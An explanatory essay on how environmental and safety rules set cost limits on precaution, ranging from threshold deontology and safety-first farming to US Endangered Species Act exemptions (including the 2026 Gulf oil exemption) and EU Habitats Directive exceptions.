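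Stefánsson points out that the original problem returns at the threshold if we ignore risks that lawyers call *de minimis*, or too small to matter, sensible as such a threshold seems. Suppose CERN ignores any risk below one in a billion. If Rössler's warning leaves the estimate just below that and another professor's support moves it just above, CERN must stop, however valuable the experiment. Stefánsson's argument applies equally to the threshold in Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), which defends lexical priorities against the charge that they lead to unacceptable decisions under risk. According to Stefánsson, Lee-Stronach ignores a possibility if its probability is too low relative to that of the most likely alternative.

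Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities, an objection that Barrington (2022) raises in a thesis on ethics and decision theory. A plant might have a 1 percent chance of disaster that comes from twenty different faults, each with a 0.05 percent chance. If the government ignores anything below 0.1 percent, an analyst who lists the faults separately can ignore all of them, but one who combines them cannot. The government can avoid this problem in the example by requiring analysts to add up every route to the same catastrophe before applying the threshold, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

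When a tiny change in the evidence brings a risk under a strict priority, the government may have to give up any amount of output. Under a bounded priority, the same change can cost it no more than K, so the jump at the threshold remains but is limited.

### Putting safety first, up to a point

Agricultural economists have developed a related rule for poor farmers, for whom a bad harvest can mean losing the farm. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, calls it lexicographic safety first. Each farmer has a target income d, below which he may have to sell the water buffalo that pulls his plough. If F(d) is the chance that a farming method leaves him below d, and α is the risk he can accept, the method's safety score is

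1 − max(α, F(d)).

The farmer chooses the method with the highest safety score and breaks ties by expected profit. Under the formula, any method with a risk of α or less counts as safe enough, so making it safer doesn't raise its score.

In the running example, an α of 0.1 percent makes A and B count as equally safe, so the farmer chooses B for its higher output. An α of 1 percent leads him to C. Safety first ignores any reduction in risk below α, while the safe minimum standard stops requiring protection when the cost becomes intolerable. The difference matters most when no method is safe enough, because the farmer must then take the one with the lowest risk, whatever it does to his profit. With α at 0.1 percent, he would choose a method with a 0.9 percent risk and an output of 5 over C, and lose 125 in output. Safety first therefore becomes a strict priority in the most dangerous cases,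 which are often the cases where a cost limit would release a government from its duty.

The farmer's risk also accumulates. If he accepts a 5 percent chance of disaster every season, he has about a 64 percent chance of at least one disaster in twenty seasons.

Roumasset tested the rule on 67 rice farmers in two Philippine provinces, using data from 1971 and 1972. He estimated each farmer's target income from the farmer's debts, savings and household expenses, and compared actual fertiliser use with two predictions. Safety first explained 53 percent of the variation, slightly less than the 58 percent explained by assuming that farmers maximised expected profit. The results were close because safety and profit seldom conflicted. Fertiliser made harvests more variable but usually did not make a disastrous income more likely, and for farmers with the highest targets it made one less likely.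 The data are therefore little help in determining which goal farmers put first when the two conflict.

### Why this number?

In moral philosophy, threshold deontology has the structure of a bounded priority. Deontologists believe some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Threshold deontologists agree, but make an exception when the consequences of refusing would be terrible enough. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds this view, would not torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but might do so if enough lives were at stake.

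Larry Alexander criticized Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the problem is that nobody can explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Alexander also showed that a threshold has strange implications just below it. If torture becomes permissible to save a thousand people and 999 are in danger, it might be permissible to push one more person into danger, because the torture would then be permissible and would save them all.

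Anthony Ellis argued in 1992 that any threshold must be arbitrary. According to Cook's *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017), he reasoned that murder is wrong because of the act itself, while the case for an exception rests on what the act would achieve. The two considerations have no common scale, so we can't show at what point one outweighs the other. The same objection applies to K if preventing a catastrophe and producing more goods are different kinds of aim. If these aims do have a common scale, a government can weigh them directly and doesn't need a limit.

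One reply, made in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), is that the most stringent obligation wins on both sides of the threshold. Below it, that is the duty not to torture, and above it, the duty to prevent the disaster. On this view, the threshold is the point where the second duty becomes stronger than the first, not an improvised exception added to the theory. But this doesn't show where that point lies.

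Cook thinks the threshold is a range. In Ellis's example, terrorists will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless we murder someone. Cook suggests that the murder might be wrong if it would save fewer than 50 people, permissible but not required if it would save between 50 and 100, and required if it would save more than 100. He would locate the range by asking where people's moral intuitions become uncertain and where they become firm again. He accepts that a range has edges too, but sees nothing mysterious about edges that follow people's intuitions.

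This seems a fair account of how people think about hard cases, and an official could use it to set K. She might find that almost everyone would pay 15 to avoid the danger, almost nobody would pay 35, and opinions differ in between. But Stefánsson's work on vague thresholds shows that the range may bring back the circles. He imagines a series of public health policies, each of which brings some economic gain and puts one more patient in intensive care than the last. If a single patient can never turn an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, a government may accept each policy in turn until it reaches one that is clearly catastrophic, which no gain could justify compared with the first policy. If the government is forbidden to choose whenever the answer is unclear, it may have no permissible option.

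A precise limit somewhere within the range avoids this. Its position would be somewhat arbitrary, and how much that matters depends on the options. With the baseline fixed at 130 and the least risky option within the limit as the fallback, any K from 18 up to just under 30 leads to B, but a K of 17 leads to C, which has ten times the chance of catastrophe.

The encyclopedia also describes a sliding threshold, which is higher for worse acts. This answers the complaint that one number can't suit every wrong, but it may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. Similarly, a cost limit that rises in proportion to the risk turns into cost-benefit analysis. Threshold deontologists also disagree about how to reason once they have passed the threshold, a disagreement that parallels the choice between fallback rules.

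Alexander's puzzle about the 999 people has a counterpart here. A company that prefers C has a reason to make B more expensive. If it neglects B until B's output falls from 112 to 109, B drops below the floor of 110 and the government must allow C. A fixed baseline does not prevent this, because the company changes the safe option, not the reckless one. Under cost-benefit analysis with V at 5,000, the neglect would not get C allowed, because B's net value would fall only from 107 to 104, still far above C's 80.

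## When is a cost intolerable, and who decides?

Nobody can show that any exact cost limit is right, so economists who defend the safe minimum standard have mostly discussed what kind of judgment sets the limit and who should make it. Bishop treated it as a judgment about fairness between generations, which economists could inform but not settle. But only the generation that bears the cost takes part in the decision, and it has an obvious reason to find the cost too high.

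In 1991, Alan Randall proposed making the exception hard to use. A government that wanted to abandon the standard would have to go through an extraordinary decision process, like the special committee review for exemptions from the US Endangered Species Act. This process can work without an agreed cost threshold, but the people running it still have to decide what is intolerable, and the result may depend on who appoints them.

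Michael Farmer and Randall argued that a society less willing to make sacrifices must apply the standard earlier. Suppose a town takes 12,000 fish a year from a lake, more than the lake can replace. With 40,000 fish left, the lake replaces 9,600 a year, so the town can stop the decline by cutting its catch by 20 percent. With 30,000 left, the lake replaces only 8,400, and the cut must be 30 percent. A town that would accept a 30 percent cut can wait until the stock falls to 30,000, the edge of the critical zone, but one that would accept only 20 percent must act at 40,000, because it would later refuse the larger cut and lose the fishery. Reluctance to make sacrifices is therefore a reason for a higher floor, though people usually cite it as a reason for a weaker standard.

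These answers consider the cost to society as a whole. The German economist Ulrich Hampicke asked for whom the cost has to be intolerable. A cost that is small for a country may close the only sawmill in a town.

### Six fish and a one percent limit

Economists have written a lot about the standard but seldom used it in real cases. Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, applied it to endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin river systems. They concluded that the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act is consistent with the standard.

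Under the Act, the government must ignore cost when it lists a species as endangered, but must consider economic effects when it designates critical habitat, the areas essential to the species' recovery. It may exclude an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the exclusion would cause extinction. In habitat designation, cost can therefore justify excluding only areas that the species could survive without.

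Four of the fish live in the Colorado and its tributaries, where dams had evened out the spring floods that the fish need for breeding. *The Endangered Species Act and Critical Habitat Designation* (Watts, Noonan and colleagues, 1997) describes how economists, including Brookshire, estimated the cost of helping the fish. The operators of two large dams would release more water in spring and less in autumn, which would reduce hydropower at times when it was valuable and leave fewer days fit for rafting. Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico would take less water for farms and cities than they had planned. The water they left in the river would flow downstream, mostly to California.

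The economists then traced these changes through each state's economy with an input-output model, which describes every industry's product as a recipe made from other industries' products. If X is the output of each industry, Y is what final buyers want, A records how much each industry needs from the others per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, then

X = (I − A)⁻¹Y

Suppose every industry spends 20 cents of each dollar of output on supplies from local firms. If farmers sell $10 million less, their suppliers lose $2 million, the suppliers' suppliers lose $0.4 million, and so on, for a total loss of $12.5 million. The real models had 20 industries, and the economists ran them for 1995 to 2020 with and without measures to help the fish.

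The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Determination of Critical Habitat for the Colorado River Endangered Fishes* (1994) gives the results.

| State | Change in yearly output ($ million, 1991 prices) | As a share of output | Change in jobs by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | −12.3 | −0.028% | −613 |
| Utah | −3.6 | −0.006% | −74 |
| Arizona | −1.0 | −0.0008% | −26 |
| Colorado | −0.8 | −0.0006% | −56 |
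| Wyoming | −0.4 | −0.002% | −5 |
| Nevada | +7.0 | +0.015% | +209 |
| California | +16.8 | +0.0013% | +1,162 |
| All seven | +6.5 | +0.0003% | +393 |

To judge whether a loss was significant, the economists compared it with the normal ups and downs of the national economy. Between 1959 and 1991, yearly growth averaged 2.85 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.26 percentage points, and unemployment averaged 5.95 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.52 points. The economists reasoned that an economy could absorb changes within this range. To be safe, they set a stricter limit, which according to Watts and colleagues was a deviation of one percent from projected economic activity. New Mexico's figures imply a yearly output of about $44 billion, so its limit was about $440 million a year, roughly 36 times its predicted loss. The Service excluded no area on economic grounds.

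The Service's own wording of the limit, "a 1 percent SD from the projected baseline", is less clear. SD means standard deviation. If the Service meant one percent of a standard deviation, the limit would be about 0.023 percent of output, and New Mexico's loss would exceed it. The version in Watts and colleagues is more plausible, since two of them worked for the Service, but an agency should state a cost limit clearly when it writes one into a rule.

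The second study covered two fish species in the Virgin River, which runs through a fast-growing part of Utah, Arizona and Nevada. Water agencies there could make up for the water left to the fish by building planned projects sooner, or partly by getting households to use less. In present value, the region would lose $59.8 million in output between 1995 and 2040 under the first approach and $20.9 million under the second. Washington County, Utah, would bear most of the loss either way.

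Watts and colleagues report the larger regional loss as 0.0001 percent, but in an economy producing $28 billion a year, it is closer to 0.01 percent. They seem to have printed fractions as percentages. With the same correction, Washington County's loss rises from 0.0016 to 0.16 percent, still well under the limit. The Service again excluded nothing for economic reasons.

These results are good evidence that protecting the fish was cheap for the region as a whole, but weaker evidence that one percent was the right limit. A recession usually ends, and much of the lost output returns. The cost of protection can recur every year, and an economy that can absorb a loss for one year may not be able to absorb it permanently.

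The economists also assigned only part of the total cost to critical habitat and the rest to the earlier listing of the species, a decision in which the law doesn't let officials consider cost. The habitat share was 50 percent for the Virgin and 10 percent for the Colorado, where the government had listed two of the fish 26 years before the study. If New Mexico's loss of 0.028 percent is a tenth of the total, the total is about 0.28 percent. The fish would still have passed, but a species that cost the state five times as much could have failed on its total cost while passing on its habitat share.

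### Who pays for the water

The seven states had a net gain, but New Mexico lost while California gained. Much of New Mexico's loss came from farming, because protecting the San Juan River could stop the Navajo Tribe from expanding its irrigation project near Farmington. The regional gain would not console Navajo families hoping for irrigated land. By 2020 New Mexico would lose about $10 million a year in crops and livestock feed, while California's farms would produce $13 million more.

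Berrens, McKee and Farmer argue in *Incorporating distributional considerations in the safe minimum standard approach* (1999) that officials should consider who bears a cost when judging whether it is intolerable. This improves on a test that looks only at the total cost. But protecting almost any habitat would ruin someone, even if only one rancher, so the standard would almost always be suspended if ruin for anyone were enough. If only ruin for the whole country counted, a rich country would never suspend it.

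The northern spotted owl shows how much it may matter whose gains and losses are counted. Officials assessing the owl's habitat in the Pacific Northwest measured cost by the change in logging jobs in each county, then excluded about 40 percent of the habitat they had first proposed. Watts and colleagues suspect, but admit they cannot be certain, that a broader analysis would have saved more habitat because it would have counted workers who found other jobs and timber companies that cut more trees elsewhere. Protecting the owl also restricted a large industry directly, so a broader analysis might still have shown a heavy cost.

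Officials could respect both levels by using the total cost to decide whether to protect the species and the local cost to decide whom to compensate. Measured in output, California gained more than New Mexico lost, so it could have compensated the Navajo farmers for their loss and still gained. Ciriacy-Wantrup had proposed something similar for farmers who had to follow conservation rules. But if nobody pays the compensation, the local loss remains, and it is hard to see why officials should ignore it.

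### Limits in safety law

Laws on workplace safety and pollution also need a point at which precaution may stop. *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (Keating, 2003) defines the feasibility standard as a requirement that regulators remove every significant risk they can "without crippling the activity at issue". The safe-level standard requires them to remove all significant risk, whatever the cost. American law, for example, requires a reasonable certainty that pesticide residue on food will harm nobody. English law has a third rule, from a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, but the court gave no figure for "grossly".

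Suppose that uncontrolled toxic fumes in an industry would do $100 million of harm a year, and that the industry can choose among five levels of ventilation. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Ventilation | Total cost | Harm that remains | Extra cost per extra dollar of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Good | 25 | 35 | 0.60 |
| Better | 50 | 15 | 1.25 |
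| Very good | 90 | 5 | 4 |
| Sealed | 150 | 0 | 12 |

Cost-benefit analysis stops at "good", because the next step costs more than it saves. The English rule requires "better" if "grossly disproportionate" means a cost more than three times the benefit. The feasibility standard requires "very good" if the industry could survive a cost of $100 million. The safe-level standard requires sealed rooms if the remaining risk is significant, even if the industry then closes.

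Keating says that the safe-level standard normally allows the least risk, the feasibility standard more, and cost-benefit analysis the most. The order can change when an industry is poor. If this industry could survive a cost of only $20 million, the feasibility standard would require only the "basic" level of protection, and workers would be less protected than under cost-benefit analysis.

The English rule is nearly a cost-benefit analysis with the benefits multiplied by three. Its limit rises with the size of the risk, so it avoids the odd results of a fixed K, but it gives safety extra weight rather than priority. Feasibility is closer to Bishop's exception, because it depends on what the payer can bear, but it has the same difficulty with groups. Leaving one valley undrilled is easily feasible if the activity is the national oil industry, but it ends the activity if that is defined as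 drilling in the valley.

The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that the feasibility standard has no defensible moral basis. Past the point where costs equal benefits, society spends more than a dollar to prevent a dollar of harm, and it could use the money better elsewhere. Keating replies that fairness sometimes requires this spending. People who profit from a risk can compensate a victim for a minor injury afterwards but not for death, so they can only be fair to a potential victim when they impose the risk. Keating thinks it is unfair to risk someone's life for benefits that are trivial to the people who receive them.

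The argument that nobody can repair the harm later also applies to extinction, and it supports paying more than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend. Keating's fairness argument requires identifiable kinds of victims and beneficiaries, and that requirement is harder to meet when the victims are future people who may or may not have needed a fish species. The fairness argument also doesn't explain why the survival of an industry should be the limit on costs. A society can let an industry shrink or close if it helps the workers find other jobs, as it often does when technology changes.

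### Is "intolerable" too vague?

Rolfe complained that nobody had defined "unbearable costs". A common reply is that the rule works mainly by shifting the burden of proof. Protection goes ahead unless its opponents show that it costs too much, so officials don't need an exact limit when nobody can show a large cost.

The Colorado study illustrates this reply. Besides the input-output models, the economists built a model in which prices adjust and firms can switch between labour and capital, and used it to estimate the total gain or loss to consumers and producers. The result depended on whether building new power stations to replace some of the lost hydropower would use workers and equipment that were otherwise idle. Protecting the fish would bring a net gain of $1.55 million if it did, and a net loss of $3.09 million if it did not.

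The economists put no money value on saving the fish. An official who went by these totals alone would designate the habitat under the first assumption and refuse under the second. If opponents bore the burden of proof, the official could designate it under either assumption, because neither total was close to a serious loss for an economy producing $1.3 trillion a year.

Shifting the burden of proof to opponents of protection settles less when costs are high. They need to know what to prove, and "intolerable" doesn't specify whether that is a loss of one percent or ten. Opponents also often know their own costs best and have a reason to exaggerate them, so officials need a way to check their estimates. Depending on their sympathies, officials could accept weak evidence or reject strong evidence and still claim to be following the rule.

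Vague legal standards can still bind people if an independent body applies them and gives reasons, because later decisions can build on earlier ones. English courts have applied the phrase "grossly disproportionate" for more than 70 years, and British law now requires an employer accused of a safety offence to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Juries also apply "reasonable doubt" without a numerical threshold.

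More calculation may help less than it seems to. After a federal appeals court revived the economic provision on critical habitat in 2001, the Service's analyses became more quantified and complex. Amy Sinden, a law professor, criticises this trend in *Why Less is More in the Economic Analysis of Critical Habitat Designations* and argues that formal cost-benefit analysis should not replace older ways of taking cost into account. *Critical habitat for threatened and endangered species* (2014) calls the economic analysis that officials use to justify exclusions controversial.

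It also matters when the limit is set. In November 1993, the Fish and Wildlife Service published its draft estimates of what protecting the Colorado fish would cost and, on the same day, asked the public to help develop criteria for deciding which costs were significant. Commenters could therefore see how large a loss the limit would have to allow or forbid. An agency can also put off protection without calling any cost intolerable. The Service failed to designate habitat for one of the fish, the razorback sucker, until environmental groups sued and a court ruled in 1992 that it had broken the law.

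## What happened where a law included such an exception?

When the US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, it made no exception for cost. Section 7 requires every federal agency to ensure that nothing it does, funds or permits is likely to threaten the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. Laws from the 1960s had required agencies to protect species only as far as was practicable. Congress dropped that qualification, then added an exception in 1978 after the Act had stopped a dam. The rule can therefore be compared with and without an exception, though only roughly, because the committee that grants exemptions has decided just four cases.

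### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that builds dams and sells electricity, began the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered, and opponents of the dam sued. By 1978 the dam was almost complete and had cost more than $100 million.

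That June, in *TVA v. Hill*, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the dam. It held that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost" and that section 7 plainly made no exception for a project well under way. Congressional committees had kept recommending money for the dam, sometimes adding that the Act did not prohibit its completion. The Court did not accept this as an exception because it thought Congress had deliberately left out the earlier qualification.

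The ruling gave protecting a species absolute priority over other goals, in an unusually unsympathetic case. An economist would have ignored the $100 million already spent, since stopping the dam could not recover it, but many members of Congress saw a finished dam going to waste because of a tiny fish. In November 1978 Congress kept section 7 but created the Endangered Species Committee, which can let a project go ahead even if it causes a species to die out.

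### A committee that can permit an extinction

Journalists call the committee the God Squad. Six of its members are federal officials: the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. The president also appoints one person from each affected state. Under the law, as it appears in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, an exemption needs at least five votes, which members must cast in person. The committee must find that:

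1. No reasonable and prudent alternative to the project exists.
2. The project is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species.
3. The project is of regional or national significance.
4. Neither the agency nor the applicant made an irreversible commitment of resources, after consultation with wildlife officials began, that ruled out such alternatives.

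When the committee grants an exception, it must also order measures to limit the harm, such as captive breeding or buying habitat, and the applicant pays for them.

The second test resembles a cost-benefit analysis with a margin of safety, rather than the kind of cost limit Bishop had in mind. Suppose a dam would bring benefits of $60 million, and a smaller project that spared the fish would bring $40 million, including the value of the fish. An official could find the dam clearly better, although giving up $20 million in benefits would not be intolerable for the United States.

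The fourth test stops an agency from building most of a dam and then arguing that refusing an exemption would waste the money. A company uses the same tactic when it neglects a safe option until that option becomes too expensive.

The ordinary procedure is slow and public. An agency has 90 days after consultation to apply. The Interior secretary then has 20 days to check the application and 140 to hold a hearing and report, and the committee has 30 days to decide. *Trump resurrects ‘God Squad’ to bend the ESA* (Doyle and Northey, 2025) quotes the total, 280 days, from the Congressional Research Service. All the committee's meetings and records are open to the public. Randall modeled his extraordinary decision process on this kind of procedure.

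Two other clauses can override the committee's judgment. If the secretary of state certifies that an exemption would break a treaty, the committee may not consider it. If the secretary of defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee "shall grant" it, and the clause does not mention a hearing, alternatives or costs. No defense secretary made such a finding for more than 47 years.

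### Two dams and an owl

The committee decided its first two cases on the same day in January 1979. It unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, although the dam's supporters had assumed that an official body would prefer a nearly finished dam to a fish. The committee's staff had left out the money already spent and compared the remaining costs, including the farmland the dam would flood, with the future benefits. Even with no value placed on the fish, the benefits fell short by roughly $700,000 a year.

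They then went back to Congress, where Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers engineered legislation that exempted the dam, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*. It passed as part of a spending bill in September 1979, and the reservoir filled soon afterward. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and later found more populations elsewhere. The government reclassified the snail darter as threatened and took it off the list in 2022. Congress could not have counted on the fish surviving when it allowed the river to be flooded.

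The other case concerned Grayrocks, a dam on the Laramie River in Wyoming that would supply water to a large coal-fired power station. Whooping cranes, which rest downstream on the Platte River in Nebraska, also needed the water. The power companies had already settled with Nebraska and conservation groups, and the committee granted the exemption on similar terms. The companies limited their water use and paid $7.5 million into a trust that looks after crane habitat. The flock then had about 75 birds and now has more than 500. The trust is only partly responsible for this growth, because other people protected the cranes' breeding and wintering grounds.

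In the third case, the Bureau of Land Management wanted to hold 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The Bureau cited the loss of logging jobs and of timber income for local counties. In May 1992 the committee exempted 13 of the sales by five votes to two, the smallest majority the law allows.

Environmental groups alleged that White House staff had privately pressed committee members to vote for this exemption. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that such contacts would be illegal and ordered a hearing into the allegation. The Bureau, by then under a new president, withdrew its request. Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration* is therefore not quite right to say that a court overturned the exemption. The public record that slowed the procedure also gave opponents a way to challenge a vote they thought improper.

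Three more applications ended before the committee decided them, according to Doyle and Northey. The committee then had no cases for more than thirty years, mainly because few projects reached the point of needing an exemption. An agency first consults wildlife officials, who can suggest changes that let the project proceed. Between January 2000 and June 2017, the fisheries branch of NOAA carried out 19,826 informal consultations and 4,934 formal ones, and seldom found that a project would threaten a species' survival. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li found in 2015 that none of the 88,290 consultations the Fish and Wildlife Service had recorded since 2008 had stopped a project or forced extensive changes to it.

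These numbers fit Ciriacy-Wantrup's expectation that protection would usually be cheap, but they also fit the suspicion that wildlife officials avoid findings that would start a political fight. Consultation records are not enough to determine which explanation matters more, because they don't include what officials would have concluded without that pressure.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), told the Interior secretary to convene the committee at least every three months. If it had no applications, the committee or its representatives were to look for obstacles to energy projects in species law. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the exemption provision, told Doyle and Northey that the committee had no authority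 until it received a valid application. The committee evidently did not meet on that schedule, since *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that its meeting on March 31, 2026, was its first in decades.

Nobody had applied for an exemption by the ordinary route. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had notified the committee's chairman by letter on March 13 that national security required an exemption for all oil and gas activity under the federal offshore program in the Gulf of Mexico. Newsday reported that a federal judge refused a request from the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, to postpone the committee's meeting. The six federal members voted unanimously for the exemption 18 days after Hegseth's letter, and no state representative signed the order.

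According to the committee's order, in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the usual application rules and standards do not apply once the defense secretary has made his finding. So, by its own account, the committee did not judge whether drilling was worth the danger to wildlife. The Interior Department's *Endangered Species Committee* still describes the committee as a body that takes up only extremely rare situations, when planning, consultation and mitigation have failed.

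Hegseth argued that lawsuits to protect wildlife were making it impossible for companies to plan. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, reports that Hegseth pointed to the war with Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off about a fifth of the world's oil supply. The Gulf produces 15 percent of American oil, according to the government. His worry about lawsuits had some basis. In August 2024 a court in Maryland threw out the biological opinion, the document that set the conditions for drilling, and the industry warned that being without one could halt or seriously slow all operations.

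But the court delayed the effect of its ruling, and officials issued a new opinion in May 2025, so there was no gap between the two opinions. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that until the exemption, companies had followed the alternatives and other protective measures that officials required. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* says that the Act had not led the government to deny any permit. Earthjustice represents environmental groups in court, so it has an interest in saying this, but the Congressional Research Service's account suggests the same.

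This matters because, on Ciriacy-Wantrup's approach, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest effective protection. Closing the Gulf would be enormously expensive, perhaps intolerably so. But the dispute was over measures such as slowing ships so that they strike fewer whales, which costs much less. A committee applying the ordinary tests would have had to ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, and the industry was already working under one.

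The main species at risk is the Rice's whale, with about 50 animals left. A federal study found that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17 percent of the population. The order keeps the protective measures in the agencies' own drilling program, but agencies no longer have to comply with section 7 for these activities. Nearly three weeks after the vote, E&E News' *What God Squad exemption ESA confusion reigns in Gulf drilling* reported that NOAA's fisheries branch insisted the animals still had protection, while some environmentalists did not know which rules remained. The Marine Mammal Protection Act, a separate law, still covers the whales.

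The exemption covers leases issued through 2029 and lasts as long as the activities do. The biological opinion behind it assumes 40-year leases, so the exemption could still be in effect in the late 2060s, long after the war that Hegseth cited.

Courts have not yet ruled on whether national security required any of this. In June 2026 the Maryland court dismissed a challenge to the new biological opinion because the exemption had made the challenge pointless (Mondaq, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*, 2026). In November a federal district court in Washington dismissed three lawsuits against the exemption, ruling that only the courts of appeals could hear them. The first of the November rulings also dismissed a claim against Hegseth's finding (RTTNews, *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026). The exemption remains in effect (RTTNews, *Court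 Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling*, 2026).

Environmental groups also filed petitions in the courts of appeals but later withdrew them. According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), published on December 1, they have 60 days to appeal the Washington rulings. Oil and gas interests are still pursuing a case in the Fifth Circuit, which has set oral argument for January 6, 2027. The case concerns whether the committee can require any protective measures as a condition of an exemption. If the companies win, exemptions may no longer include the law's fallback rule.

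### Leaving land out of critical habitat

The 1978 amendments also created a less visible exception, which lets officials leave areas out of critical habitat on economic grounds. The agency that draws the map decides what to leave out after taking public comments, with no need for a committee, hearing or vote by cabinet officials.

An exclusion also does less than an exemption. Federal agencies still may not threaten the species' survival, but they may destroy its habitat in the excluded area if doing so does not threaten that survival. An exclusion has the largest effect on land that a species needs for its recovery but does not occupy now.

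Officials use this exception far more often than the committee's, and it can affect much more land. In 1992 the committee exempted only 13 timber sales from the spotted owl's protections, and even that exemption did not last. In January 2021, the last month of the first Trump administration, the Fish and Wildlife Service excluded about 3.4 million acres from the owl's critical habitat. Ten months later, under President Biden, the Service reduced the exclusion to about 204,000 acres. The owl's needs had not changed in that time, so the weighing of benefits seems to have depended mostly on which administration was in office.

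Landowners can also use the exception in court. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered 1,544 acres in Louisiana that the Service had designated as habitat for the dusky gopher frog, although the frog no longer lived there. The designation might have cost the owners up to $34 million in lost development. The Court held that judges could review the Service's refusal to exclude the land, a decision some courts had left entirely to the agency. The Service later removed the land from the designation.

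### Article 6(4) of the EU Habitats Directive

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of sites called Natura 2000. Authorities may normally approve a project only if they are certain it will not harm the integrity of a site. Article 6(4) allows an exception if no alternative solution exists, the project serves an overriding public interest (which can be social or economic), and the government takes all compensatory measures needed to keep the network as a whole intact.

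The rules are stricter for habitats and species in danger of disappearing, which the Directive calls priority types. Only human health, public safety or major environmental benefits can justify the harm, unless the government first asks the European Commission for an opinion. The Commission gave fewer than 30 such opinions in the Directive's first two decades, and almost all were favourable. For other sites, governments only have to tell the Commission how they are compensating for the damage, and their reports are too patchy for a reliable count.

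An overriding public interest can be quite ordinary. In 2000 the Commission accepted Hamburg's plan to fill in about a fifth of the Mühlenberger Loch, a protected tidal bay on the Elbe, so that Airbus could expand its aircraft factory. Jobs were the main justification, and many large investments would qualify by this standard.

Under the European system, unlike the American rules on critical habitat, governments cannot leave out a site on economic grounds. The European Court of Justice established this in 1996, in a case about Lappel Bank, a mudflat in the Medway estuary in England. The British government had left it out of a protected area for birds so that the port of Sheerness could expand. The Court ruled that governments could consider economic arguments only later, under the exception procedure, but by then the port had already turned the mudflat into a car park. The government later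 paid for a new 115-hectare wetland at Wallasea Island in Essex, but it did not open to the sea until 2006, so the birds that had fed on Lappel Bank had no official replacement for about ten years.

There are other reasons to doubt that compensation makes up for the loss. In a 2014 case about widening a Dutch motorway, the European Court of Justice refused to count a promised new meadow as preventing harm to an old one, because the benefits of new habitat are hard to predict and take years to appear. A 2012 review of 621 restored and newly created wetlands by David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues found that, on average, their biological structure remained about a quarter below that of comparable natural wetlands, even after many decades. Compensation also assumes that one site can replace another, so the third condition of Article 6(4) would be impossible to meet for critical natural capital,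 which by definition has no substitute.

In 2023 the EU made the exception easier to use for renewable energy projects. Under its revised renewable energy law, authorities must generally presume that wind farms, solar plants and their grid connections serve an overriding public interest, instead of judging this site by site. The presumption almost automatically satisfies one of the exception's three conditions, but developers must still show that no alternative exists and compensate for damage. Supporters would say that climate change threatens the same habitats, which is a better reason than most.

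### Why some exceptions stay rare

| Exception | Who decides | Conditions | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Committee, ordinary route | At least five members, voting in public | Four tests, plus measures to limit harm | Two exemptions, for one dam and 13 timber sales |
| Endangered Species Committee, national security | The defense secretary | A finding that the exemption is necessary | One exemption, for the Gulf's offshore oil and gas industry |
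| Critical-habitat exclusion | The agency that designates the habitat | Benefits of exclusion outweigh benefits of inclusion, and no extinction | Frequent, sometimes covering millions of acres |
| Article 6(4), ordinary sites | National authorities | No alternative, overriding interest, compensation | No reliable count |
| Article 6(4), priority types, for economic reasons | National authorities, after a Commission opinion | The same three conditions | Fewer than 30 opinions in 20 years |

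The two routes differ much more in procedure than in the strictness of their written tests, so strictness does not explain the pattern. The committee's ordinary test, that benefits must clearly outweigh those of the alternatives, is not much harder to meet than the test for excluding habitat. But the ordinary route takes most of a year, and cabinet members have to vote for a possible extinction in person and on the record. An exclusion appears alongside the map in a long technical document.

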